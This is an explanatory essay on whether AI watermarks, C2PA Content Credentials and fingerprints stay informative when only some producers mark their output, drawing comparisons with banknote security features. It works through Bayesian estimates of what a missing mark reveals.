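# Can content provenance marks survive when only some producers adopt them?

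## What content provenance marks are and how they can be missing

A provenance mark is any signal on an item that shows where it came from or how it was made. Examples include the paper watermark, which is the image visible in a banknote held up to the light, and the signed record that some cameras write into a photograph's file. Some AI companies now add marks too, including AI watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals put into text, images or sound as a model generates them. Unlike banknote and camera marks, which go on genuine items, AI watermarks go on machine-made ones.

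Not all AI companies have adopted these marks, and it is an open question whether the marks can survive partial adoption. A mark survives as information if a checker can still learn something about an item from finding the mark or not finding it. It survives as a practice if producers keep applying it while their competitors don't. One kind of survival is possible without the other. A company might go on marking for years because a law requires it, long after most of what circulates carries no mark. A mark that checkers find useful could also disappear if the firms that apply it lose customers to firms that don't. Banknotes offer a long record for comparison, since issuers have kept adding security features, counterfeiters have adapted, and protected notes have circulated beside unprotected ones.

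Public debate tends to call every technique for labelling AI output "watermarking". *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for methods that embed a detectable pattern in the content itself. The narrower definition is more useful because embedded patterns, signed records and fingerprints go missing in different ways.

### A watermark in the choice of words

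A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermarks that Google and Anthropic use change the source of the randomness but not the probabilities.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates text watermarking with the opening "The weather today was cold and". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number decides between them. With the watermark on, a secret key and the few preceding words decide instead. The same key may favour "overcast" here and "grey" after different words, so a reader sees no general preference for either.

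The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). The software hashes the last four tokens and the key into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. That number fixes a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate next token. The software draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. In practice it repeats this comparison as a knockout tournament, with fresh scores in each round. Three rounds need eight candidates. The researchers generally used thirty rounds, and a faster equivalent calculation is available.

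Suppose that in a single round "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, and the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0. At least one of the two draws is "overcast" three times out of four, so the word is chosen 75% of the time instead of 50%. In other contexts the scores are just as likely to be reversed, and averaged over all possible scores, each word keeps the probability the model gave it.

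To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the scores from each run of four tokens and looks at how high the words in the text scored. The checker needs neither the model nor the prompt, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed the first scheme of this family in 2022, explains in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. In unmarked text the scores average about 0.5, since the key had no part in choosing the words. If every word were a choice between two equally likely options, the one-round watermark would raise that average to 0.625.

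A surplus that small proves nothing in a sentence and a great deal in an essay. The usual test, which *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out for a related design, counts the tokens that the key favoured and compares the count with chance:

z = (S − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ))

Here N is the number of tokens, S the number of favoured ones, and γ the share expected by chance, one half in this example. If 62.5% of tokens are favoured, a passage of 16 tokens has 10 favoured ones where chance predicts 8, so z = 1, and unmarked text would have at least that many about 23% of the time. A passage of 400 tokens has 250 where chance predicts 200, so z = 5, and unmarked text would reach that count less than once in a million tries. The surplus grows in proportion to the length, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. In *My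 AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to give a reasonable signal with a prototype at OpenAI.

Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect only where the model had a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermarking key cannot affect it. When a model has merely proofread a person's essay, only its handful of corrections can carry the watermark. Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of the signal than prose, because so much of it must be exact. Aaronson, answering a reader, thought most code had plenty of room for a watermark, given the freedom to name variables, space out lines and write a sum in either order. The amount of room must depend on the program.

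Because the watermark uses a four-token window, replacing one token disrupts only its own score and the scores of the four tokens after it. A complete rewrite replaces all the text the checker would have measured.

### A signed record inside the file

Images and other files can carry a different kind of mark, which leaves the picture itself unchanged. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. In an example from its specification, a camera writes a set of statements about a photograph, including details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the picture data. The hash is a short code that changes if the data change at all. The camera lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim with a private key, and embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the JPEG file.

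To check the file later, software looks for a signed manifest, verifies the signature and confirms that the signer's certificate is on a trusted list, and recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. If all three tests succeed, the checker knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered the signed content since. C2PA (2025) states in its FAQ that the checker still doesn't know whether the signer told the truth.

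Taking a screenshot can remove a provenance mark unintentionally. The phone saves the pixels on its display as a new file, without the original's manifest. Copying the manifest across would not help, because the new image data would not match the hash in the manifest. Social media sites cause a similar problem when they shrink or recompress uploads. This changes the bytes, even if the viewer sees no difference, and many sites' software either drops the manifest or leaves one that no longer matches. A site could avoid this by signing a new manifest for the smaller copy and listing the original as its parent.

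C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and embed an identifier for that copy in the picture as an invisible watermark. The watermark alters the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that a matching decoder can still read after ordinary processing. Software can then use the identifier to find the manifest.

### A fingerprint and a registry

A fingerprint leaves the item unchanged, so it is a mark only in a loose sense. Software computes a short code from the content, and someone stores that code in a registry with a record of where the item came from. Later, a checker computes the code for another copy and searches the registry for the closest entry. The codes are designed so that small changes to a picture change them only slightly. One old method compares the average brightness of different blocks of the image, which resizing hardly affects. PDQ, a widely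 used method from Meta, reduces a picture to 256 bits.

An archive can register fingerprints of photographs it published decades ago, because fingerprinting doesn't change the item, whereas a watermark has to be added before release. However, the risk of false matches grows with the registry. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) puts the tolerable error rate for a service with millions of items at one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, about one in ten unregistered pictures would match someone else's record in a registry of a million entries. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review any match from a fingerprint search.

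An AI company could do something similar for text by storing everything its model writes and searching the store on request. Aaronson considered this in 2022 and saw two difficulties. Answering queries might reveal what other customers used the model for. And for text that many sources would produce word for word, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers, a match would be weak evidence that the model wrote it.

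### Producer, carrier and checker

Whether a mark works depends on three parties, and any of them can be the reason it is missing. The producer makes the item and decides whether to mark it. The carrier passes the item along, and may be a social media site, a messaging app, or a person who forwards a picture or pastes a paragraph into an email. The checker checks where the item came from, and may be a newspaper's fact-checker, a teacher, a platform's software or a cashier with a banknote.

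A mark is sometimes missing because the producer never applied it. The company may mark none of its output or only part of it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several such gaps, including text from models that did not yet support marking and file types that still do not. With some older Claude models, customers who change the settings that govern how the model picks among likely words may get text without a reliable watermark. A mark's coverage is the share of relevant items that received it when they were made.

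Other marks are lost in handling, when a site recompresses a photograph or an editor folds a few marked sentences into a longer article. A photograph can also lose its valid mark without being altered. A camera that signs a picture offline cannot fetch a trusted time-stamp, and if nobody adds one before the signing certificate expires, the manifest becomes invalid. Removal is deliberate, typically done so that the item will pass as unmarked. Aaronson acknowledged from the start that a person could defeat the watermark by having another AI paraphrase the marked text. Survival, in a narrow, measurable sense, is the share of marked items whose mark a checker can still detect, and it depends on both loss and removal.

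A mark can also be intact but unreadable to a particular checker. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's watermark. For files, Kazempourradi and colleagues counted 44 watermarking methods and 9 fingerprinting methods on C2PA's register in September 2026, and a decoder for one watermarking method cannot read another. Access to detectors can also be limited. Anthropic lets anyone check a file for its Content Credentials, but has so far opened its text detector only to certain organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Aaronson complains that Google restricted its text detector so heavily that it was of little use to colleagues who wanted to check students' essays.

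In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker with unrestricted use of a detector can mount an "oracle attack", altering an item and retesting it until the detector no longer responds. They also describe checking a file for a manifest, then a watermark, then a fingerprint. A file that fails all three checks ends up in the same category whether someone stripped its marks or it never had any. They expect most files to end up there until C2PA spreads.

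### Levels of banknote security

Central banks have long put several security features on the same banknote because the people and machines that check it have very different equipment. Reconnaissance's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features*, a reference entry for the currency trade, attributes the usual four-level grading to the European Central Bank. Level 1 covers features that the public can verify with their unaided senses, such as the paper watermark or the feel of the note. Level 2 features need a device, such as an ultraviolet lamp at a shop till or the sensors in a payment machine. Level 3 features are covert, generally rare chemicals or compounds that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify. Level 4 is forensic examination.

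The banknote supplier Giesecke+Devrient distinguishes only three levels and reserves the third for central banks. It also notes that one feature can serve several checkers at once. For example, anyone can see a security thread by holding the note to the light, and the thread can also contain machine-readable elements. According to the trade publication Currency News, an issuer that faces little threat from sophisticated counterfeiters may omit level 3.

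By this grading, the AI watermark is badly named, because a paper watermark is a level 1 feature, whereas a text watermark with a secret key and a restricted detector is closer to level 3. Content Credentials sit near level 2, since anyone with the right software can read them. Visible logos on AI images come closest to level 1, but Young and colleagues point out that people can easily remove or forge them. AI text copied out of the chat window has no level 1 mark.

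| Mark | Who applies it | Who can read it | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI watermark in text | AI company, as the model writes | Holders of the key and anyone they admit to the detector | Short or constrained text, rewriting, a different company's key |
| Content Credentials | Camera maker, software maker or AI company | Anyone with C2PA software | Screenshot, recompression, deliberate stripping, expired certificate |
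| Fingerprint | Whoever registers the item | Anyone with access to the registry | Nobody registered the item, or the copy has changed too much |
| Banknote feature, level 1 | Central bank | The public | Counterfeiter omitted it, or the note is older than the feature |
| Banknote feature, level 2 | Central bank | Cashiers with a lamp, machines with sensors | As for level 1, or the checker has no device |
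| Banknote feature, level 3 | Central bank, if it chooses to | Central banks | As for level 1, or the issuer did without it |

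## Marking what is genuine and marking what is artificial

An authenticity mark, such as a banknote's security feature or a camera's signature on a photograph, appears on genuine items but not on fakes. An artificiality mark, such as an AI watermark, appears on machine-made items but not on human-made ones. Someone holding a banknote wants it to have its security features, because a shop may refuse a note without them, but someone passing off an AI picture as a photograph would like its mark to disappear.

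The two kinds of mark face different attacks. A counterfeiter needs to produce a convincing security thread and gains nothing by removing one from a genuine note, so an authenticity mark must be hard to forge. Someone making a deceptive AI picture starts with a marked picture and needs an unmarked one, so an artificiality mark must be hard to remove. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) draw this contrast in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* and extend it to digital signatures like those in Content Credentials. A signature should become invalid when anyone alters the document, whereas an AI watermark should remain detectable after considerable editing.

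It is hard for one watermark design to mark both genuine and artificial content. If a camera embedded a durable watermark meaning "taken by this camera" in every photograph, someone could replace a face in one of them and a checker would still find the mark on the altered picture. If an AI company instead used a fragile watermark, which Young and colleagues describe as becoming invalid after mild changes, a deceiver could remove it by saving the picture at a lower quality.

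### Honest printers and reluctant forgers

Suppose eight honest printers issue a town's money, and each stamps its notes with a design that is hard to copy. Shopkeepers accept stamped notes and refuse plain ones. This rule works as well against twenty forgers as against one, because none of them can make the stamp. If a printer stops stamping, shops refuse its notes and its customers go elsewhere, so nobody has to force the printers to take part.

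In another town, genuine notes carry no stamp. The council forces three of the five forgers there to stamp COPY on everything they print. A shopkeeper who sees the stamp knows the note is fake, but an unstamped note could be genuine or come from one of the two forgers the council cannot control.

Suppose each of five forgers prints 100 fake notes a week, 80 for theatres and schools that want play money and 20 for customers who mean to spend them. If three of the forgers stamp their notes, 60% of the fake notes carry the stamp. The dishonest customers now have a reason to switch to a forger who doesn't stamp, an effect called displacement. If all of them switch, the three compliant forgers print 240 notes a week and the other two print 260. The stamp still covers 48% of the fake notes, but none of the ones that anyone tries to spend. The compliant forgers have also lost a fifth of their trade.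 Real deceivers are less thorough, and shopkeepers would catch those who didn't know about the stamp or didn't bother to switch.

The COPY stamp might still help a town clerk estimate how many copies are in circulation. Susser and colleagues recommend using AI watermarks in roughly this way, and compare it to testing wastewater to track a disease through a community. A signal too weak to prove anything about one student's essay can help a university estimate how much of its students' work comes from AI. Susser and colleagues accept that this estimate would miss output from producers that don't mark. They also expect fewer people to strip watermarks that nobody uses to block or punish them, although a stamp that shopkeepers ignore would not protect the shopkeepers from copies.

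The honest printers' system also harms some people, such as a villager who can't spend savings held in notes older than the stamp. Photographers whose cameras can't sign pictures could be in a similar position, and Young and colleagues want industry to work on displays and media literacy so that people don't dismiss genuine pictures that lack credentials. The system also fails if a forger gets hold of a stamp.

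### Who wants the mark

In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues tested whether honest producers gain from an authenticity mark. In late 2024 they showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Some pictures had no credential, some had only the Content Credentials logo, and others had more detail, up to a full panel describing the picture's source and editing. On a seven-point scale, trust in the news outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo alone and 0.50 points higher with the full panel. Outlets that the public trusted less gained slightly more.

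The researchers wrote some of the details themselves when they couldn't find the real ones, and they used the same placeholder text about edits throughout. Readers couldn't check any of it. The result therefore shows that news organisations have a reason to display credentials, including fake ones if they are dishonest.

Honest shoppers want banknotes to have a security thread, but AI users seldom have a comparable reason to want a mark. Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office could get an AI signature on a release its own staff had drafted, just by having Claude tidy or translate it. A translation carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word. Even an honest writer may therefore want the mark removed.

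California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarise it, requires providers of generative AI to put a hidden disclosure in everything their systems produce. From January 2028, it also requires makers of cameras and other recording devices to give users the option of adding provenance data. Photographers who expect to benefit from the mark may add it without being required to.

### One standard for both purposes

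Content Credentials began as an authenticity mark. According to Young and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research built a prototype for certifying news reports and videos from trusted sources, and the work later grew into a standard that also covers disclosing AI-generated content. C2PA's implementation guidance includes an example of an AI-generated video whose manifest identifies a trained algorithm as the source. In another example, a newspaper crops a photojournalist's signed picture and adds its edits to the record. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* describes using Content Credentials in a growing number of the company's generative tools, and Google's Pixel 10 phones attach them to every photograph from the built-in camera app.

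C2PA's principles keep the format neutral by covering only whether a checker can validate the provenance data, not whether the data are "good" or "bad". Most people, however, will see an icon and never read the data. C2PA wanted its icon, a pin with the letters CR, to convey trust. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* reports that LinkedIn used a C2PA tag to mark AI-generated pictures. Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* describes the site using Content Credentials to help photographers show that a picture is theirs. A user who had learned to read the icon as an AI label could easily mistake a photographer's picture for an AI-generated one.

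A signed manifest is a weak mark of artificiality because it is easy to detach from a file. Susser and colleagues reason that checkers could deter people from detaching it only by treating a missing manifest as suspicious. Producers would then have to attach manifests to human-made items too, so the manifest would again serve as an authenticity mark.

Watermarks in the pixels are harder to strip than signed manifests, and some AI companies use both. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that the two can contradict each other. They generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and embedded an invisible watermark in each. They then signed the pictures with a manifest that recorded an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for the picture's source. The signature was valid and the watermark was detectable,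 so someone who checked only the manifest would see an ordinary edited picture, while someone who checked only the watermark would see AI output.

Nemecek and colleagues say the specification permits this omission. C2PA's guidance asks for the source when someone creates a picture, but the manifest recorded only an edit. In the experiment, the team issued its own signing certificate, which a checker with a list of trusted signers should reject, so a real deceiver would need a trusted program that would sign the same incomplete record. When the team's software compared the manifest with the watermark, it classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including some that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The researchers knew of no checking service in use that made this comparison.

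A genuine picture can also be labeled as artificial. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a real photograph and uses an AI tool to fill in a trivial patch of it. The tool correctly signs the file as AI-modified, and a crude display then labels the whole photograph as AI. Similar mislabeling has happened without an attacker. Susser and colleagues report that Meta changed its labels after users complained that it was marking their retouched photographs as AI-made.

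Some in the industry now favour putting more weight on marking genuine items. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that Google doesn't want to sort pictures into "AI" and "not AI", because research suggests that people take unlabelled pictures to be real when only AI pictures have labels. Google would instead distinguish between media that carry verifiable proof of how they were made and media that don't. An honestly signed AI picture would then be in the same category as a signed photograph, and viewers would have to open the record to tell them apart. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects it to be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He means that cameras would sign pictures as they take them.

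### Dennett's comparison with counterfeit money

*The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in *The Atlantic* by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, used money as a model for marking AI. Its counterfeit people were AI systems that pass for human beings. Dennett worried that they would exploit people's fears until the public gave up control over its own affairs, and he agreed with the historian Yuval Noah Harari that AI should have to disclose that it is AI. He suggested doing this with a "watermark" system like the EURion Constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers recognise. He argued that this kind of protection had reduced counterfeit money to a nuisance for most people, who don't examine every $20 bill.

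Dennett chose the banknote feature that most resembles an AI watermark, a pattern of rings. The rings appear on genuine notes and are easy to draw, but a counterfeiter has to remove them from the image before a copier will reproduce the note. They work because the central bank prints them and because copier makers, who have no stake in the counterfeiter's success, build machines that detect them. An AI watermark would need the same cooperation from producers and from whoever carries or displays the content.

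Money has an advantage over AI because most currencies have a single issuer. The European Central Bank decides which features a euro note has, and every new note has them. AI has many producers, some of which don't mark their output, and anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it privately. Central banks also mark their own product to protect it, while Dennett was asking the makers of the counterfeits to identify them. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called Dennett's essay alarmist and noted that it was scathing about companies such as Google and OpenAI, the kind of companies his proposal depended on.

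Issuers of money generally have a legal monopoly too. Making imitation notes to spend is a crime, so a box of notes without security features is probably evidence of one. Nobody has a monopoly on writing sentences, and an unmarked paragraph is nothing unusual. The rule Harari proposed would require AI producers to mark their output, but it would not make unmarked text suspect in itself. Most AI output isn't a counterfeit of anything either. A company that asks a model to summarize a meeting is not deceiving anyone, so a mark on the summary shows how it was made but is not evidence of dishonesty.

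A shop that accepts a counterfeit note normally loses its face value, because central banks don't exchange fakes for real money. Someone who reads an AI-written post without realising it may lose nothing, and the harm may fall instead on the person the post impersonates. The comparison with money is much closer when the person or institution deceived also bears the loss, such as a bank customer fooled by a cloned voice or a university that awards a degree for a machine's essays. But Dennett's remark about the $20 bill suggests that people are protected mainly by someone else having checked the money, rather than by their own caution.

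Those checks happen because cash keeps passing through people and machines equipped to make them. A note may go from a till to a bank and then to a central bank's sorting machine, and a fake is likely to be caught and withdrawn along the way. AI text can spread from reader to reader without going back to the company that holds the key. Social media sites are the closest equivalent to a till, and Susser and colleagues note that Meta already labels some AI content using its own and other companies' marks. But a shop that accepts a fake note loses its value, while a platform may earn as much from a fake post as from a real one. Dennett's proposal is therefore most promising for services from large companies that the law can reach, where most users don't intend to deceive anyone. It offers much less protection against a deceiver who can choose another producer.

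### Where the comparison holds

| Point of comparison | Banknotes | AI marks | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden features | Central banks' sorting machines read some features that the public cannot | Only holders of the key, and those they admit, can read a text watermark | Yes |
| Several marks on one item | Different features serve the public, shops and central banks | A picture can carry both a manifest and a watermark | Partly, because the manifest and the watermark can contradict each other |
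| Which items carry the mark | Genuine notes | Machine-made items | No, but it holds for signed camera photographs |
| Main attack | Forgery | Removal | No, except for features such as the EURion rings that stop machines from copying a note |
| What the holder wants | To keep the mark | Often to lose it, even when honest | No |
| Who must cooperate | Usually one issuer, which benefits | Many producers, including those that deceivers prefer | No |
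| Legal position of an unmarked item | Usually evidence of counterfeiting, unless the note is older than the feature | Normal for human work | No |
| Who pays for a missed fake | The person or shop holding it | Often a third party | Partly, as in fraud and exam cheating |
| Where checks take place | Tills, banks and sorting machines | Some platforms, and organisations with access to a detector | Partly |

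## What a missing mark tells you

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays and AI wrote 400 of them. AI companies watermarked 60% of those 400, or 240. Editing destroyed the watermark in a fifth of the 240, so a detector that could read every company's mark would find it in 192. The other 808 essays show no watermark, and AI wrote 208 of them. Before the check, an essay picked at random had a 40% chance of being AI-written. Finding no watermark lowers that to 26%.

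Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability on new evidence, gives the answer for any pool of items:

P(AI-made | no mark) = p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the AI share of the pool, c is coverage, s is survival, and f is the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-made items in which it wrongly finds a mark. The product cs is the share of AI-made items in which the detector finds a mark. The numerator is the share of the pool that is AI-made with no detected mark, and the denominator adds the share that is human-made with no detected mark. In the essay example, f is zero.

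### Coverage, survival and the pool

The table keeps the AI share at 40% and f at zero, and changes only how often the detector finds a mark on AI-made work.

| Situation | c | s | Chance that an unmarked item is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers who mostly avoid marking tools | 5% | 80% | 39% |
| Checker can read only one company's mark | 25% | 80% | 35% |
| The university above | 60% | 80% | 26% |
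| Nearly all tools mark, and nearly all marks last | 95% | 95% | 6% |

Coverage and survival enter the formula only as a product, so a durable watermark can't make up for companies that don't apply one. If no student could erase the mark, the clean essays would still include 160 AI-written ones that never had it, and the chance that a clean essay was AI-written would fall only from 26% to 21%. Similarly, for a checker who holds a single company's key, c is only that company's share of all the AI-made items in the pool, even if the company marks everything it produces.

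The coverage figure also has to fit the people the checker is worried about. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 reference letters, and fraudsters wrote 400 of them with AI. The fraudsters used a marking tool for only 5% of their letters, so 20 letters start with a watermark and the detector finds 16. Any other letter still has a 39% chance of being AI-written, barely lower than the 40% chance before the check. This is true even if 60% of the general public's AI text carries a watermark.

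What a missing mark tells you depends as much on the share of AI content as on the mark itself, and that share varies from place to place. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated it for the web by running AI detectors on 5.1 million pages. The detectors look for habits of style, not watermarks, and the researchers corrected for their errors using labelled texts and pages from before 2022. About 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected, which are mostly small businesses and personal pages. With the university's values of c and s, an unmarked page would have a 6% chance of containing AI text on the best-connected sites and a 16% chance on the least connected.

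Setting f at zero is a simplification. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) showed that Google's SynthID, which sets its detection threshold from a sample of known text, can fail to keep its promised error rate when new text differs from that sample. In *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, Ye (2026) tested two other designs, including Aaronson's, by scoring 12,000 human-written documents under three different keys, and found no robust departure from the expected rate.

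False positives hardly matter when the detector finds no mark. If the university's detector wrongly flagged 5% of human essays, an essay with no detected mark would have a 27% chance of being AI-written instead of 26%. False positives matter much more when the detector does find a mark. In a class where AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the same detector would flag about five human essays for every AI-written one.

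### Why banknotes need almost every note marked

Authenticity marks need a different formula, because the items without a mark are the fakes and some of the genuine items. Let q be the share of fakes in the pool and a the share of genuine items that still carry a readable mark. If no fake carries one, then:

P(fake | no mark) = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

If a set of 1,000 photographs contains 200 fakes, all unsigned, and only 1% of the genuine photographs are signed, then 792 genuine photographs are unsigned. An unsigned photograph then has a 20% chance of being fake, about the same as any photograph in the set. If half of the genuine photographs are signed, the chance is 33%. If 90% are signed, it is 71%, because only 80 of the unsigned photographs are genuine. An unsigned photograph is more likely to be fake than genuine once more than 75% of the genuine photographs are signed.

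A signature becomes useful at much lower coverage than a missing one does. Even at 1% coverage, a viewer can trust the eight signed photographs, provided that fakers can't sign. Young and colleagues doubt this condition holds for ordinary offline cameras, and want signing to happen in a protected area of the device's hardware.

Fake photographs may be common in some pools of images, but counterfeit banknotes are very rare. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) put the rate at 9 counterfeits per million genuine notes, down from 27 per million in 2015. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 per million for euro notes in 2025. These rates compare the fakes found in a year with the notes in circulation, so they are only a rough guide to the chance of being handed a fake, for which ten per million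 is a convenient round figure.

| Share of genuine notes with the feature | Genuine notes without it, per million | Fakes per million genuine notes | Chance that a note without it is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| 99.999% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 10 | 91% |

If 99% of genuine notes had a security feature, a shopkeeper who refused every note without it would still turn away a thousand honest customers for each counterfeit refused. The table also assumes that no counterfeit has the feature. That is roughly right for a careful checker, since the ECB reports that most fakes have no security features or only very poor imitations. Good imitations would make the figures in the last column even lower.

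### When this kind of item should carry a mark

Shopkeepers can still be right to refuse a banknote for one missing feature, because they compare it with notes of the same design rather than with all the notes in circulation.

Suppose a central bank added a hologram to its latest series of notes, 5% of the genuine notes in circulation are older, and ten notes per million are fakes without a hologram. Each million notes then includes about 50,000 genuine ones without a hologram, so a note without one has about a one in 5,000 chance of being fake. Now suppose a shopkeeper sees that the note has the new design. If a printing fault leaves the hologram off one genuine note in ten million, and five of the ten fakes copy the new design, the chance that this note is fake is about 98%. The chance is much higher because nearly every genuine note of the new design has a hologram.

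The five other counterfeiters avoid the inference by copying the old note. A class helps a checker only to the extent that deceivers can't choose to stay outside it.

A newsroom that signs every photograph also creates a class of pictures that should carry a mark. If a picture attributed to that newsroom appears unsigned on the newsroom's own website, the missing signature is strong evidence that something is wrong. If 20% of the pictures attributed to the newsroom are fake and 99% of the genuine ones are signed, an unsigned picture has a 96% chance of being fake. On a social media site that strips signatures from four pictures in five, the chance is only about 24%. The class therefore has to be defined by where the checker found the picture as well as by who is said to have produced it. A faker can respond by attributing the picture to an anonymous bystander, but then loses the benefit of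 the newsroom's reputation.

An AI watermark can also serve as an authenticity mark when someone claims that a particular model wrote a text. Anthropic has committed to marking the output of every Claude model launched since August 2, 2026, and lists older models that now support text watermarks. Suppose a person posts several pages of offensive prose and says that Claude Opus 5.5, a model on that list, wrote all of it. If half of such posts are invented, and the detector would find the watermark in 90% of the real ones, then a post in which it finds no watermark is 91% likely to be invented or altered. This test is much weaker for older Claude models whose watermark depends on the customer's settings, and for a single sentence from any model.

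Anthropic warns that AI may have played a part in making an item even if no mark is detected. This is consistent with the transcript example, because the warning concerns text that could have come from anyone, whereas the person posting the transcript has named the model.

### The argument that silence reveals bad news

Economists have a more ambitious argument that would make a missing mark damning even if nobody had measured coverage. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many it contains. The seller need not label it, but any label must be true. A buyer who sees no label should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six.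 Sellers therefore do best to state the full number, and only the owner of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. For photographs, this would mean that every honest photographer signs and every unsigned picture is a fake. It corresponds to a = 100% in the formula for authenticity marks, where the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is 100% whatever the value of q.

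Signed photographs don't meet several of the conditions for Grossman's result. In his model, labelling costs nothing and buyers can check labels for free. But a photographer needs a camera that signs, and the signature must survive every site the picture passes through. An unlabelled box of apples reflects the seller's choice, whereas a photograph may lack a signature because a site removed it.

The buyer must also know that the seller had something to disclose. Milgrom explicitly assumed that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding information. He suggested studying cases where it is uncertain how much the salesman knows, but did not pursue this. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes such a case, in which the seller's tests of a product are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who learns that the product is good says so, while one who learns that it is bad keeps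 quiet and passes for someone whose tests were inconclusive. The buyer therefore thinks slightly better of a bad product than it deserves. People who fake pictures can hide in the same way among honest people whose phones don't sign theirs.

Honesty also has to be enforced, and Grossman relied on either laws against lying or a guarantee, such as a diamond seller's promise to take back a stone that weighs less than stated. He treated a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A Content Credential identifies the signer, but it doesn't entitle viewers to a refund if a signed picture misleads them.

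Finally, viewers must be suspicious of unsigned pictures, and a later section looks at whether they are. If they aren't, honest photographers have little reason to sign. Even if viewers are perfectly rational, the reward for signing is small at first. When 1% of genuine pictures are signed, signing removes a 20% doubt about whether a photograph is genuine, and when 90% are signed, it removes a 71% doubt. The earliest adopters gain the least and may also pay the most for equipment. Milgrom found a further limit when buyers can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A viewer who glances at an icon is in much the same position.

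The argument doesn't apply to AI watermarks, because a watermark shows that AI wrote an essay, which is usually the unfavourable fact. A person who wrote their own essay has no easy-to-add mark that proves it.

### Estimating the total from the marked part

Even when one missing mark proves little, the number of marks found in a large collection can still be informative. Suppose 12% of uploads to a site carry a detectable AI watermark, and cs is 0.48 as before. The marked uploads are 48% of the AI-made ones, so the AI share is 0.12 / 0.48, or 25%. When false positives matter, the calculation is:

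p = (m − f) / (cs − f)

where m is the share of items in which the detector finds a mark. A false-positive rate of 1% would lower the estimate to about 23%. The correction comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and set out the adjustment.

Susser and colleagues, who compared this use of watermarks to testing wastewater for disease, think watermarks have one advantage. Epidemiologists have to calibrate their readings against an independent count of cases, whereas AI companies control both the insertion and the detection of the watermark. The researchers imagine a music streaming service that publishes the AI share of each genre, so that listeners and advertisers could react without the service having to judge any single track. They also describe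 a preprint server that stopped accepting certain kinds of computer science paper that had not been peer reviewed, because AI-written submissions were overwhelming its moderators. The server relied on a rough judgement, but watermark counts could have given it numbers. In both cases the host must let someone examine a representative sample, and a streaming service that saves on royalties by playing AI music may not want to.

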